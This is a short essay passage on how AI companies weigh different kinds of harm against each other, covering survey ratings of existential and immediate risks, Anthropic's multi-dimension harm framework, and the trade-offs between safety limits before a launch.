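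Surveys do not provide an easy conversion either. In their third study, Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated the impact of existential and immediate risks similarly on a ten-point scale. This would be surprising if the ratings measured only the amount of damage, since existential risks threaten humanity as a whole. Participants may have been rating how much an outcome mattered to them, or the scale may have been too short for such different harms. Either way, a company that used these ratings to set its priorities could badly misjudge how much harm is at stake.

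Anthropic's harm framework avoids the conversion by keeping its five dimensions separate, but staff still have to decide how much each effect matters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest distinguishing disputes about facts from conflicts of values. Better evidence may settle how many people a safeguard protects, but it cannot settle how much unfair treatment of one group would be acceptable in exchange for fewer injuries in another.

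For many decisions, a company does not need to weigh one kind of harm against another. It can set one limit for help with weapons and another for unequal treatment, and require a model to meet both. But someone has to choose between unlike harms when a team can fix only one of two problems before a launch, or when a filter that reduces one harm makes another worse. Merging the rules into one document would not remove that choice.
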